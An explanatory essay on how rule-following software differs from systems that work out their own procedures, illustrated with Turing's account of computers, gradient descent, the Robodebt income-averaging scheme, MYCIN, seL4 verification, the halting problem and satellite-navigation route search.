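# Software that follows written rules and systems that work out their own procedures

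## Programs, rules, goals and training

A computer program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. For most everyday software, from payroll systems to washing machine controls, programmers worked out in advance what should happen in each situation and wrote it down. For other systems, the makers set a goal by stating what counts as a good result, and the machine works out a procedure (the steps for doing a task) by calculation, by training on examples, or by choosing one step at a time as it works. Both kinds of system run on the same hardware, but they differ in who or what worked out the procedure, and when.

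### Instructions, branches and loops

In 1950, when "computer" could still mean a person who did sums for a living, the British mathematician Alan Turing explained the machine by comparing it to such a person. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a clerk who has plenty of paper and works from a book of fixed rules, with no authority to depart from it in any detail. The machine's matching parts are a store that holds both the numbers and the instructions, a unit that performs single operations such as addition, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. Programming the machine means putting a suitable table of instructions into its store.

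A single instruction does very little. Turing's example is the ten-digit number 6809430217. The last two digits, 17, stand for adding two numbers and putting the result where the second one was. The first eight digits give the two numbers' places in the store, 6809 and 4302.

Modern processors use binary digits and work in much the same way. *Fetch, decode, execute (repeat!)*, a page from a University of Vermont computing course, traces one addition. A small storage place called the program counter holds the address of the next instruction. The processor fetches the instruction from that address and moves the counter on. It then decodes the instruction, using one part of the binary pattern to select the operation and the other parts to select the places to read from and write to. Finally, it executes the instruction. If the two places hold 7 and 5, it writes 12 into a third. The processor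 then fetches the next instruction, and it repeats this cycle billions of times a second. Every program runs this way, from a pocket calculator to a three-dimensional game.

A machine that could only go straight down its list of instructions would carry out the same ones on every run. A branch instruction avoids this by changing the program counter, usually on some condition, so that the processor continues from a different place. Turing gave the example of an instruction to go to the instruction in 6707 if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise to continue. When a branch leads back to an earlier instruction, the processor repeats the instructions in between, which programmers call a loop. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's each morning until her shoes are ready. Instead of asking him every day, she can pin up a notice in the hall, which he reads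 each morning on his way out and destroys once he has the shoes.

The following six-line program shows both. It takes the price of an item as input and works out how many weeks a person saving £15 a week will need to afford it.

1. Set the total to 0 and the weeks to 0.
2. If the total is at least the price, go to line 6.
3. Add 15 to the total.
4. Add 1 to the weeks.
5. Go back to line 2.
6. Print the weeks.

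If the price is £40, the total rises to 15, 30 and then 45, and the computer prints 3 after carrying out fifteen lines. If the price is £100, it prints 7 after thirty-one lines. If the price is zero, the condition in line 2 is true at once, and the computer carries out only lines 1, 2 and 6. The same program produces all these different runs, and the person who wrote it need not have thought about any of these prices. A mistake in the program can also affect prices the writer never considered. If line 3 added 0, the total would never rise, and the computer would repeat the loop forever for any price above zero.

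### Steps, a method, or an objective

Turing mentions the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. People can divide the work of solving it with a machine in different ways. Someone who already knows the answer can write a one-line program that prints 81 (8 and 1 make 9, and 9 squared is 81). That person has done all the thinking beforehand and supplied the steps for the computer to follow.

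Someone who has not solved the puzzle can still write a program that tests 51, then 52, and so on until a number passes. The computer reaches 81 on the thirty-first try. The programmer has supplied a method, and the computer uses it to find the answer. This is called search, which means trying out possible steps or solutions by a set method and keeping the best found. Turing pointed out that a machine could also draw numbers at random, which removes the need to keep track of the values already tried but risks trying some of them twice. A satellite navigator does a larger search when it picks a route while the driver waits, using a method that its programmers fixed in advance.

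The search program also contains a test that a number has to pass, which the one-line program lacks. That test is an objective, which is the goal as represented in the machine. In the puzzle a number either passes or fails, but an objective is more often a score to raise or lower.

Sometimes people can supply an objective but little else. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a popular account of that year's physics award, likens traditional software to a recipe and contrasts it with learning by example, which suits problems too vague and complicated for step-by-step instructions. Naming the objects in a photograph is one such problem. Almost anyone can sort pictures into cats and dogs, but writing down the steps in terms of the brightness of each pixel is very hard. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy argued in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017) that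 for a large share of real problems, collecting examples of the desired behaviour is much easier than writing the program.

When a system works out its own procedure, people supply a general method of improvement as well as an objective. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. These methods differ in how much they already contain about the task. A route-finding method has roads and junctions built into it, whereas the method that trains a network to recognise cats contains nothing about cats and would work equally well for speech. Systems such as aircraft collision avoidance fall between the two, because engineers set the penalties for undesirable events and a computer derives the rules from them.

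### Training with one adjustable number

Training means automatically adjusting the numbers in a formula so that its output scores better on an objective. In a simple case with one adjustable number, the relation to learn is y = 3x, and the machine has one example, in which x is 2 and y should be 6. People choose the form of the formula, y = w × x, and leave the value of w to be set by training. They also choose the objective, which here is to make the squared error small. The squared error is the gap between the output and the right answer, multiplied by itself, so that overshooting and undershooting both count and large gaps count for more.

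If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 short of the right answer, so the squared error is 16. Testing a slightly larger value shows which way to move w. At w = 1.01, the output is 2.02 and the squared error is about 15.84. Raising w by 0.01 has lowered the squared error by about 0.16, or roughly 16 per unit of w. Calculus gives the exact rate. The squared error is (2w − 6)², its slope is 8w − 24, and at w = 1 the slope is −16. The minus sign means that the error falls as w rises.

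The training program now moves w a little in the downhill direction. If it multiplies the slope by 0.05 and subtracts the result from w, the first update gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. At that value the slope is −9.6, so the second update adds 0.48 and gives 2.28.

| | w | Output for x = 2 | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| After one update | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
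| After two updates | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |

Each update closes two fifths of the remaining distance to 3, so after ten updates w is about 2.988. Nobody typed that number in, but people did choose the 0.05. If they had chosen 0.3, the first update would move w to 5.8 and raise the squared error to 31.36, and every further update would increase the error further.

The form of the formula also matters. If people had chosen y = x + b, training on the same example would have moved b towards 4. With b at 4, the formula gives the right answer of 6 when x is 2, but when x is 10 it gives 14 instead of 30. The objective measured the error on only one example, and both formulas can reduce that error to zero. The result of training therefore depends heavily on having many varied examples.

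A neural network is a large formula of this kind, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. To a first approximation, according to *Software 2.0*, a typical network alternates two operations. It multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds up the results, then replaces any negative result with zero. Without the replacement, a stack of multiplications would collapse into a single one, just as doubling and then tripling is the same as multiplying by six. Training adjusts every parameter the way the example above adjusted w. Nudging each one separately and measuring the error would take far too long, so training programs use backpropagation, which works back through the formula and calculates all the slopes in one pass.

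According to the Nobel account, a network that the physicist John Hopfield used in 1982 had 30 nodes and 435 connections between them, with fewer than 500 parameters. Large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, now have billions of parameters and can have more than a trillion.

The objective also varies. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2022), a one-page glossary by the computer scientist Christopher Manning, distinguishes learning to predict human-supplied labels, such as the breed of a dog in a picture, from learning to predict part of the data itself, such as the next word of a sentence. In reinforcement learning, the machine receives rewards, such as for winning a game, rather than examples of good play.

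People write the training program itself, and it can be short enough to read in full. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python code, which handle the text, calculate the slopes, define the shape of the network and update the parameters in a loop. "This file is the complete algorithm," Karpathy wrote at the top, and everything else is efficiency. But no person wrote any of the parameters that the training produces. In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy says he once tried to write weights by hand and found it "kind of hard". If the savings program goes wrong, someone finds the faulty line and corrects it, but when a network fails on some rare kind of picture, engineers add labelled examples of that kind and train it again.

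### Four questions to ask of any system

Asking whether a system follows rules doesn't identify the difference people want to know about, because every computer carries out instructions, including one running a trained network. In one respect, the network is even more regular than the savings program, which may run through three lines or thirty-one. *Software 2.0* notes that a typical network performs the same amount of arithmetic for every input.

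Some of the confusion comes from two meanings of "rule". Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as "if you see red lights, stop", which a person can consciously act on, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", which describe what happens. People wrote the multiplications that a network performs, but nobody wrote "if it has whiskers, answer cat", and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to such a rule. Stanford HAI's glossary says that AI systems contain algorithms for only a few of their parts. That is true of what people wrote about the task, but false of what the processor does.

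Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules of operation if they describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that those rules stay the same, and that learning changes lesser rules that hold only temporarily. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In the example above, w goes from 1 to 2.988 over ten updates, but the instruction for updating it does not change.

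Four narrower questions are more useful:

- Who wrote the steps?
- When did the course of action become settled?
- Who set the goal, and in what form does the machine have it?
- Can anyone read the procedure and say beforehand what it will do?

A person wrote all six lines of the savings program, and once she had finished, only the price was left to fill in. The goal of affording something was in her head and does not appear in any line. Anyone who reads the lines can tell that the computer will print the price divided by 15, rounded up.

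People write the program that trains a network to sort photographs, and training produces the network's parameters. The network's procedure is settled when training ends, before the first user submits a picture. Its goal is expressed as a number, the error on a set of labelled examples, so the goal omits anything those examples leave out. Systems that work towards a stated goal can also differ in when they decide what to do. A car's navigation system calculates a whole route after the driver enters a destination, whereas a language-model agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.

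Whether people can read a system's instructions and whether they can predict its behaviour are separate questions. Turing had put a small program on the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of its storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. Someone with the instructions could have worked it out. Turing expected something like the reverse for learning machines, whose teacher would often be very largely ignorant of what went on inside them but still able to some extent to predict their behaviour.

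Developers now describe their own products in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the company's Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anthropic's researchers built tools to trace the computation inside a model. Even on short, simple prompts, the tools captured only a fraction of it, and a person needed a few hours to understand what they captured from a prompt of a few dozen words. Engineers accept this because the results are often better. In 2017, Karpathy illustrated the choice as one between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate model that they do not.

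## A benefit calculation and a medical rule base, where people write every rule

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to find and recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People wrote all of the system's rules, which were simple enough to explain in a few sentences. The department nevertheless used them to demand money from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis.

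### How Robodebt found a debt

The rate of many Australian benefits depends on what the recipient earns in each fortnight, and recipients report those earnings as they go. The tax office has its own figures for people's employment income, but for the year as a whole. Robodebt compared the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which reports an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes a process that comes down to five steps:

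1. Take the person's employment income for the year from the tax office.
2. Divide it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. For each fortnight on benefit, compare this average with the income the person reported.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person for evidence that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to show this, demand repayment of the benefit that the extra income would have ruled out.

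In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the year's other 13 on benefit. She earns nothing in those fortnights and reports this correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so step 2 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the program calculates that she should have received A$450 less in each fortnight on benefit. It therefore finds a debt of A$450 × 13 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

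If she had earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights and reported nothing, the same method would have calculated her debt correctly. Averaging works for people with steady earnings. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the first of two judgments on a class action over the scheme, points out that many people on benefits have casual, part-time or intermittent work. For them, the average is unlikely to match their earnings in any given fortnight.

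Step 4 gave people a chance to correct the mistake, but it made them disprove a debt that the department had not established. The scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed records several years old. If they did not produce them, the department could take the money from later benefit payments, tax refunds or bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors.

### One rule and its authors

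The government set up a public inquiry in 2022, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported the following July. It found that averaging did not calculate income the way the Social Security Act required, that the results were often wrong, and that the demands made recipients and their families suffer. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

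Officials had known about the problem before the system started. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia's second judgment in the class action, quotes the Royal Commission's account. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that what counted under the law was a person's actual income in each fortnight, and that averaging might not be consistent with this. Policy staff warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would need to change. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the government would assess income the same way as before.

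The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while that proposal was being prepared. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. Outsiders could also see what was wrong with averaging. In ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the social policy professor Peter Whiteford recalls warning about it in 2017 and thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

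The computer applied the rule to everyone. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission describing the system as "extremely rigid" and saying it would stay in place until people changed its rules. It behaved like the clerk in Turing's explanation of the computer, who has no authority to depart from the rule book. A human official who saw that someone had been out of work for half the year could have asked whether an average made sense, but none of the five steps includes that check.

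The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million of it from 381,000 people. It later promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money. In 2021, the court approved a settlement of a further A$112 million. The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the system was unlawful.

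The Royal Commission then published thousands of internal documents, and two members of the class action sought to appeal the settlement. The parties signed a new settlement in September 2025. The Federal Court of Australia approved it on 23 June 2026, so no court tried the new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside the law. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 claimants had registered, and the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

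People could work out what had gone wrong without studying the program's behaviour. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia declared a debt decision invalid if it relied only on tax office data, averaged as if the person had earned at a constant rate, with no other evidence that they had. The fault is in step 2 and in how step 5 uses it. The rest of the program could have been free of errors. Better programming would have carried out these steps more reliably, but the debts would still have been wrong.

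People chose these steps in advance, and the system applied them to each person's figures to calculate the result. The purpose was to recover genuine overpayments, but the program did not measure whether it was doing so. Anyone with the rules and a person's income record could have worked out the debt on paper. The people who received the demands could not check them as easily, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

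### MYCIN and the order of its rules

People can also write every rule of a program without deciding the order in which the computer will use them. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN worked out which bacteria were likely and recommended drugs to cover them. It was an early expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. People still disagree about whether such programs legally count as artificial intelligence.

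*Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), a collection of work on MYCIN that Bruce Buchanan and Shortliffe edited, gives many of its rules in English. One of them amounts to this:

- If the infection is a primary bacteraemia (an infection of the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body),
- and the culture came from a part of the body that is normally sterile,
- and the organism probably entered through the gut,
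- then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a specialist's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, on a scale where 1 means certainty. Another rule gives 0.6 for *Bacteroides* if the organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and does not hold a particular laboratory stain. When both rules apply and their conditions are certain, MYCIN starts with 0.7 and adds 60% of the remaining 0.3, which gives 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.88. The order of the rules does not change the result.

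MYCIN chose which rules to use by backward chaining, which means starting from a question and working back to the facts needed to answer it. To recommend a treatment, it had to determine which organisms needed treating, which depended on their identities. It therefore collected all the rules that draw a conclusion about an organism's identity and tried each in turn. The *Bacteroides* rule depended on whether the infection was a primary bacteraemia. If MYCIN had not yet established this, it tried the rules that draw a conclusion about the type of infection, and the conditions of those rules could lead to still more rules. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, such as where the culture came from, it prompted the doctor for it. If a condition turned out to be false, MYCIN dropped the rule without checking its remaining conditions.

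Two patients could therefore lead MYCIN through different rules and questions, in an order that nobody at Stanford had written down. Specialists could add a rule about *Bacteroides* without saying where it belonged, and the program would find it whenever the organism's identity was in question, whereas moving one line in the savings program could ruin the result. With several hundred rules, however, the people writing them could not think through every combination in advance.

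MYCIN's rules and its method of choosing between them were fixed before a consultation, but the sequence of steps depended on the doctor's answers. Its goal was also more explicit than Robodebt's, because everything it did began with the question of treatment. It did not score how well patients recovered or change its rules based on past cases.

Doctors could inspect MYCIN's reasoning while using it. If a doctor asked why it had asked for a particular fact, it displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and if the doctor asked how it had reached a conclusion, it listed the rules it had used. But a readable rule can still leave out its reason. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, discusses a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but the rule does not mention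 this, so a doctor could follow it without being able to judge when an exception was worthwhile. Clancey also found that rule writers had sometimes deliberately ordered the conditions within a rule. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before considering alcoholism, which kept MYCIN from asking about alcoholism when the patient was a small child.

Victor Yu, Lawrence Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). They took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten recommendations for each. Five came from infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, and one each came from MYCIN, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know which recommendations came from a computer, rated each one as equivalent to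 their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Source of the recommendation | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable, out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 42.5% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

Outside experts found MYCIN's advice about as acceptable as that of good specialists. Its lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, in a test with ten patients, which is too small to show that the program was better. The experts often disagreed with one another, since even the best set of recommendations failed to satisfy them about a third of the time. MYCIN never missed an organism that a drug could have treated. However, the test covered only the choice of drugs from written case summaries, and hospitals never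 adopted MYCIN for routine care.

### Proving what a program will do

When people write a program's steps in a language with an exact meaning, they can sometimes prove what the program will do for every possible input. The savings program, which counts the weeks a person saving £15 a week needs to afford an item, is short enough to use as an example of such a proof.

Each time the computer reaches line 2, the total equals 15 times the number of weeks. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and it stays true because each pass through the loop adds 15 to the total and 1 to the weeks. The loop must end, because the total keeps rising by 15 while the price stays the same. When it ends, the total has reached or passed the price for the first time, so the number of weeks is the smallest that is enough. This argument covers every price, not only those someone has tested.

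Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone, Gernot Heiser and colleagues did the same for a program fit for serious use, the seL4 kernel, and described the work in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other, so an error in it can affect everything else on the machine. The team wrote a precise specification of how seL4 should respond to every request, then proved that its 8,700 lines of C code could never do anything the specification does not allow. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

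Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began proving it correct, and the proof uncovered another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods, compared with a little over two to design and write the kernel. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware worked, that a few hundred lines of lower-level code were right, and that the compiler translated C into the processor's instructions correctly. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled instructions directly.

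A proof of this kind compares a program with its specification, which people also write. In 2014, the lawyers objected to Robodebt's specification. If it had said to divide annual income evenly over the year, a team could have proved the program correct, and the program would still have calculated a debt of A$5,850 for someone who owed nothing.

### Programs that nobody can foresee

Some very short programs are much harder to predict than a kernel. One example checks each even number from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes (numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide exactly). The program will pass 4, which is 2 + 2, and 6, which is 3 + 3. In 1742, the mathematician Christian Goldbach proposed, in effect, that it will never stop. Mathematicians worked on the question for more than two and a half centuries without settling it, although a programming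 student could write the program in an afternoon and explain every line.

Turing showed in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) that no general method can work out, for every program, whether it will stop. He wrote about machines that print digits forever, and later authors restated the result in terms of stopping, or halting.

The argument supposes that someone has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program and an input, the checker always gives the right answer, either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use it inside another program, here called Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input and does the following:

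1. Use the checker to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If the answer is "stops", repeat this line forever.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

Suppose someone runs Contrary with its own text as the input. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary enters its endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Running a program and waiting does not solve the problem either, because a program still running after a year may stop the next day.

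Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every question about what a program outputs for its inputs, except questions whose answer is the same for all programs. For instance, no general method can determine whether any given program would ever print a debt for a person with no income. These results strictly apply only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, which someone could in principle go through one by one, but a memory of only 1,000 binary digits has about 10³⁰¹ states, too many to check in practice.

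The halting result played no part in Robodebt, whose consequences people could and did work out. It also allows for proofs about particular programs, and for checkers that sometimes return "don't know". But it does mean that people who write every line of a program may still be unable to foresee what it will do. Engineers who need to know in advance have to write their programs in a way that makes this possible. The seL4 team designed their kernel from the beginning so that they could prove things about it, and avoided features of the C language that would have made the code harder to reason about.

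## Satellite navigation, which picks a route by a method fixed in advance

The programmers of a satellite navigator supply only a search method, which the navigator uses to find each route. It can send the same driver to the same address by different roads on Monday and Tuesday, even though nobody has changed its program. For Robodebt and MYCIN, by contrast, people wrote rules for the decision itself, such as when to demand a repayment. A navigator also has to work out where the car is before it searches, and turn the route into spoken instructions afterwards. People wrote most of these steps by hand, but map services now use trained models for some of them.

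### Finding the car

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time on its atomic clock. The receiver compares that time with its own clock to find how long the signal took, then multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in the receiver's clock makes every distance wrong by about 300 metres. The clock in a phone is not accurate enough to avoid this error.

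A receiver can correct for the error in its own clock by using an extra satellite. In a simplified example, two transmitters stand 3,000 metres apart on a straight road, and a receiver between them measures 1,300 metres to the first and 2,300 metres to the second. These distances add up to 3,600 metres, 600 too many. The clock error affects both measurements equally, so each must be 300 metres too long. The receiver is therefore 1,000 metres from the first transmitter, and its clock is wrong by one microsecond. In three dimensions, the receiver needs four satellites because it has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error.

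Satellite positioning usually places a phone within about five metres under an open sky. The error grows between tall buildings, which block and reflect the signals. The navigation software then has to match the position to a road, a step known as map matching. The nearest road is often the wrong one. If a service road runs 15 metres from a motorway, a reading may fall closer to the service road even though the car is travelling along the motorway at 110 km/h and has passed no exit. Map-matching programs therefore also use the car's direction and check whether it could have driven from its previous position to the new one in the time available.

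In a tunnel, the navigator loses the satellite signals and switches to another rule. A built-in car system can move the last known position forward by the distance the wheels have travelled, in the direction a motion sensor gives. At 72 km/h, it moves the car 20 metres along the map every second. If the wheel sensor reads 1% too high, the position will be 12 metres out after 1,200 metres, and the error will keep growing until the signals return. A phone with no connection to the wheels may have to assume that the car is keeping its speed, so it can show the car moving when it is stopped in traffic.

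Programmers foresaw tunnels and wrote one rule for when the signal is good, another for when it is not, and a test that switches between them, though to the driver it can look as if the navigator has adapted to the tunnel. More elaborate systems continuously combine satellite and sensor data, using a formula, also chosen by people, that gives more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate at that moment.

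### Dijkstra's algorithm on five junctions

To a route-finding program, a map is a set of junctions joined by roads, each with a cost. In this example the cost is the number of minutes that a road takes to drive:

- A–B takes 4 minutes.
- A–C takes 2.
- C–B takes 1.
- B–D takes 5.
- C–D takes 8.
- D–E takes 3.

A driver wants to get from A to E. If there were only a few roads, a program could list every route and add up the minutes for each. This doesn't work on a real map because the number of routes grows too quickly as roads are added. A street grid of 20 blocks by 20 has about 138 billion routes between opposite corners, even without counting those that turn back.

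The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised a much better method in 1956. It keeps the best time found so far to each junction and repeats these steps:

1. Of the junctions not yet settled, take the one with the lowest time, and settle it.
2. For each road leaving that junction, add the road's minutes to the junction's time.
3. If this gives a lower time for the junction at the other end, record the new time and where it came from.
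4. Stop when the destination is settled.

The search starts with a time of 0 at A.

| Junction settled | Best time to B | Best time to C | Best time to D | Best time to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 | 4, from A | 2, from A | – | – |
| C, at 2 | 3, from C | 2, from A | 10, from C | – |
| B, at 3 | 3, from C | 2, from A | 8, from B | – |
| D, at 8 | 3, from C | 2, from A | 8, from B | 11, from D |

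E is the only junction left, so the program settles it at 11 minutes. It then reads the route backwards: it reached E from D, D from B, B from C and C from A. The fastest route is A-C-B-D-E.

The program never has to reconsider a settled junction. When it settled C at 2 minutes, the only other known way onwards was through B, which already took 4 minutes to reach, and driving further cannot reduce the time. This argument works on any map where no road has a negative travel time, so people can prove that the method always finds a fastest route.

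Now a traffic jam raises B–D from 5 minutes to 12. The program follows the same four steps and settles A, C and B as before. Going through B would now get the driver to D in 15 minutes, so the program keeps the 10-minute time through C. It then settles D at 10 and E at 13, and the route becomes A-C-D-E. The old route would have taken 18 minutes.

People wrote the steps of the search, but neither route appears in the program. The search produced the list of turns after the driver asked for it. Anyone with the six times can repeat the calculation on paper and get the same answer, but nobody can say today which way the program will send a driver next Friday, because the traffic reports do not exist yet. The proof also covers only the numbers the program receives. If there is a jam but the map still lists 5 minutes for that road, the program can follow its method correctly and still choose a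 slow route.

The goal is just as narrow. The program compares routes by total travel time, so it treats a road past a school the same as a bypass that takes equally long, unless someone adds a penalty to the school road.

### Shortcuts for large maps

Dijkstra's algorithm searches outward from the start in every direction, which takes too long on a large map. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares methods on a road network of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. Between randomly chosen points, Dijkstra's algorithm settled 9.3 million junctions on average and took 2.2 seconds. That might be acceptable for one driver, but a map service answers requests from many people at once. The time roughly halved when the search ran from both ends until the two searches met.

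A method called A* (pronounced "A star") is designed to avoid searching in the wrong direction. It takes the time needed to reach each junction, adds an estimate of the least time still needed to reach the destination, and settles the junction with the lowest sum. Suppose a sixth junction, F, lies one minute from A on the side away from E. Dijkstra's algorithm would settle F first. If A* estimates that the journey from F to E takes at least 11 minutes, F's total is 12. The search reaches E with a total of 11, so it ends without settling F.

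The estimate must never be too high, or A* might miss the best route. One simple way to ensure this is to divide the straight-line distance by the highest speed on the whole network, but in a city this treats every street as a motorway. The estimate for F might then be 4 minutes instead of 11, for a total of 5, and the search would examine F after all. Bast and colleagues report that A* with estimates of this kind saves little or no time when the goal is the fastest route. A* does better with landmarks, a small set of places. The program calculates the distance from each landmark to every junction in advance.

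With contraction hierarchies, the program does much more of the work beforehand. It ranks the junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. Whenever removing a junction would break a fastest route between two of its neighbours, the program adds a shortcut between them that takes the same time. In the five-junction example, it might remove B first. The quickest way from C to D runs through B and takes 6 minutes, so the program adds a 6-minute shortcut from C to D.

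The program then searches from both ends, following only roads and shortcuts that lead to more important junctions. If the ranking from lowest to highest is B, A, E, C, D, the search from A goes up to C and then takes the shortcut to D, while the search from E goes straight up to D. The two searches meet at D, for a total of 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 minutes. The program has stored that the shortcut runs through B, so it can still direct the driver through B.

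| Method | Preparation | Junctions examined | Average search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | None | 9,326,696 | 2.2 seconds |
| Dijkstra's algorithm from both ends | None | 4,914,804 | 1.2 seconds |
| Customizable route planning | 1 hour | 2,766 | 1.65 milliseconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | 5 minutes | 280 | 0.11 milliseconds |

On the Western Europe map, contraction hierarchies were about 20,000 times as fast as Dijkstra's algorithm. The figures cover only the time taken to find the length of the fastest route on a single processor core, and they leave out the time that turns add to a journey. All the methods in the table give the same answer, but they differ in how much they calculate before anyone asks for a route.

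Preparing in advance causes problems when traffic changes. With the jam on B–D, the way through B takes 13 minutes, so the stored 6-minute shortcut is wrong. Customizable route planning deals with this by preparing in two stages. The first divides the map into nested areas, based only on where the roads are. The second calculates how long it takes to cross each area. When traffic changes, the program repeats only the second stage, which took about 0.37 seconds for Western Europe on a 12-core server. The method also copes better with the time that turns add. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese map service Amap uses the method.

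Some traffic is predictable, such as the morning rush hour. A program can store a travel time for each road at each hour of the day and use the one for the hour when the car will reach that road. Dijkstra's algorithm still finds the fastest route as long as nobody can arrive earlier by setting off later.

### Spoken instructions and missed turns

The search returns a list of roads, and other rules turn it into instructions. At each junction, the program compares the car's direction on arrival with the direction in which it should leave. A change of about 90 degrees to the left becomes "turn left", while a road that carries straight on under the same name needs no instruction. The program has to give instructions farther ahead of a turn on a motorway, because a car covers 200 metres in under 7 seconds at 110 km/h, compared with about 14 seconds at 50 km/h.

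As the car moves, the program keeps comparing the car's matched position with the route. One reading away from the route may be an error, so the program typically waits for several in a row, or for map matching to place the car on a different road. It then runs the search again from the car's current position, whether the driver missed a turn, ignored it or stopped for petrol.

The new search does not favour the old route. If the jam on B–D appears when the driver is at B, the direct road to D takes 12 minutes. Going back to C takes 1 minute and the road from C to D takes 8, so the program will route her back through C if the road between B and C runs both ways. Some systems also calculate a corridor of alternative paths around the route in advance. Bast and colleagues note that this lets a device handle many wrong turns without a new search, which helps when its connection is poor.

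### What map services learn from data

In the example, someone stated that B–D takes 5 minutes. A real service has to predict such figures, and Google now uses trained models for this. Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021), in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, describe a neural network that predicts how long a route suggested by another system will take. The network works on stretches of about 20 short road segments, using current speeds and those of past weeks. For each stretch, it makes separate predictions for now and for 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. If the first stretch is expected to take 10 minutes, the program uses the prediction for 10 minutes ahead on the second.

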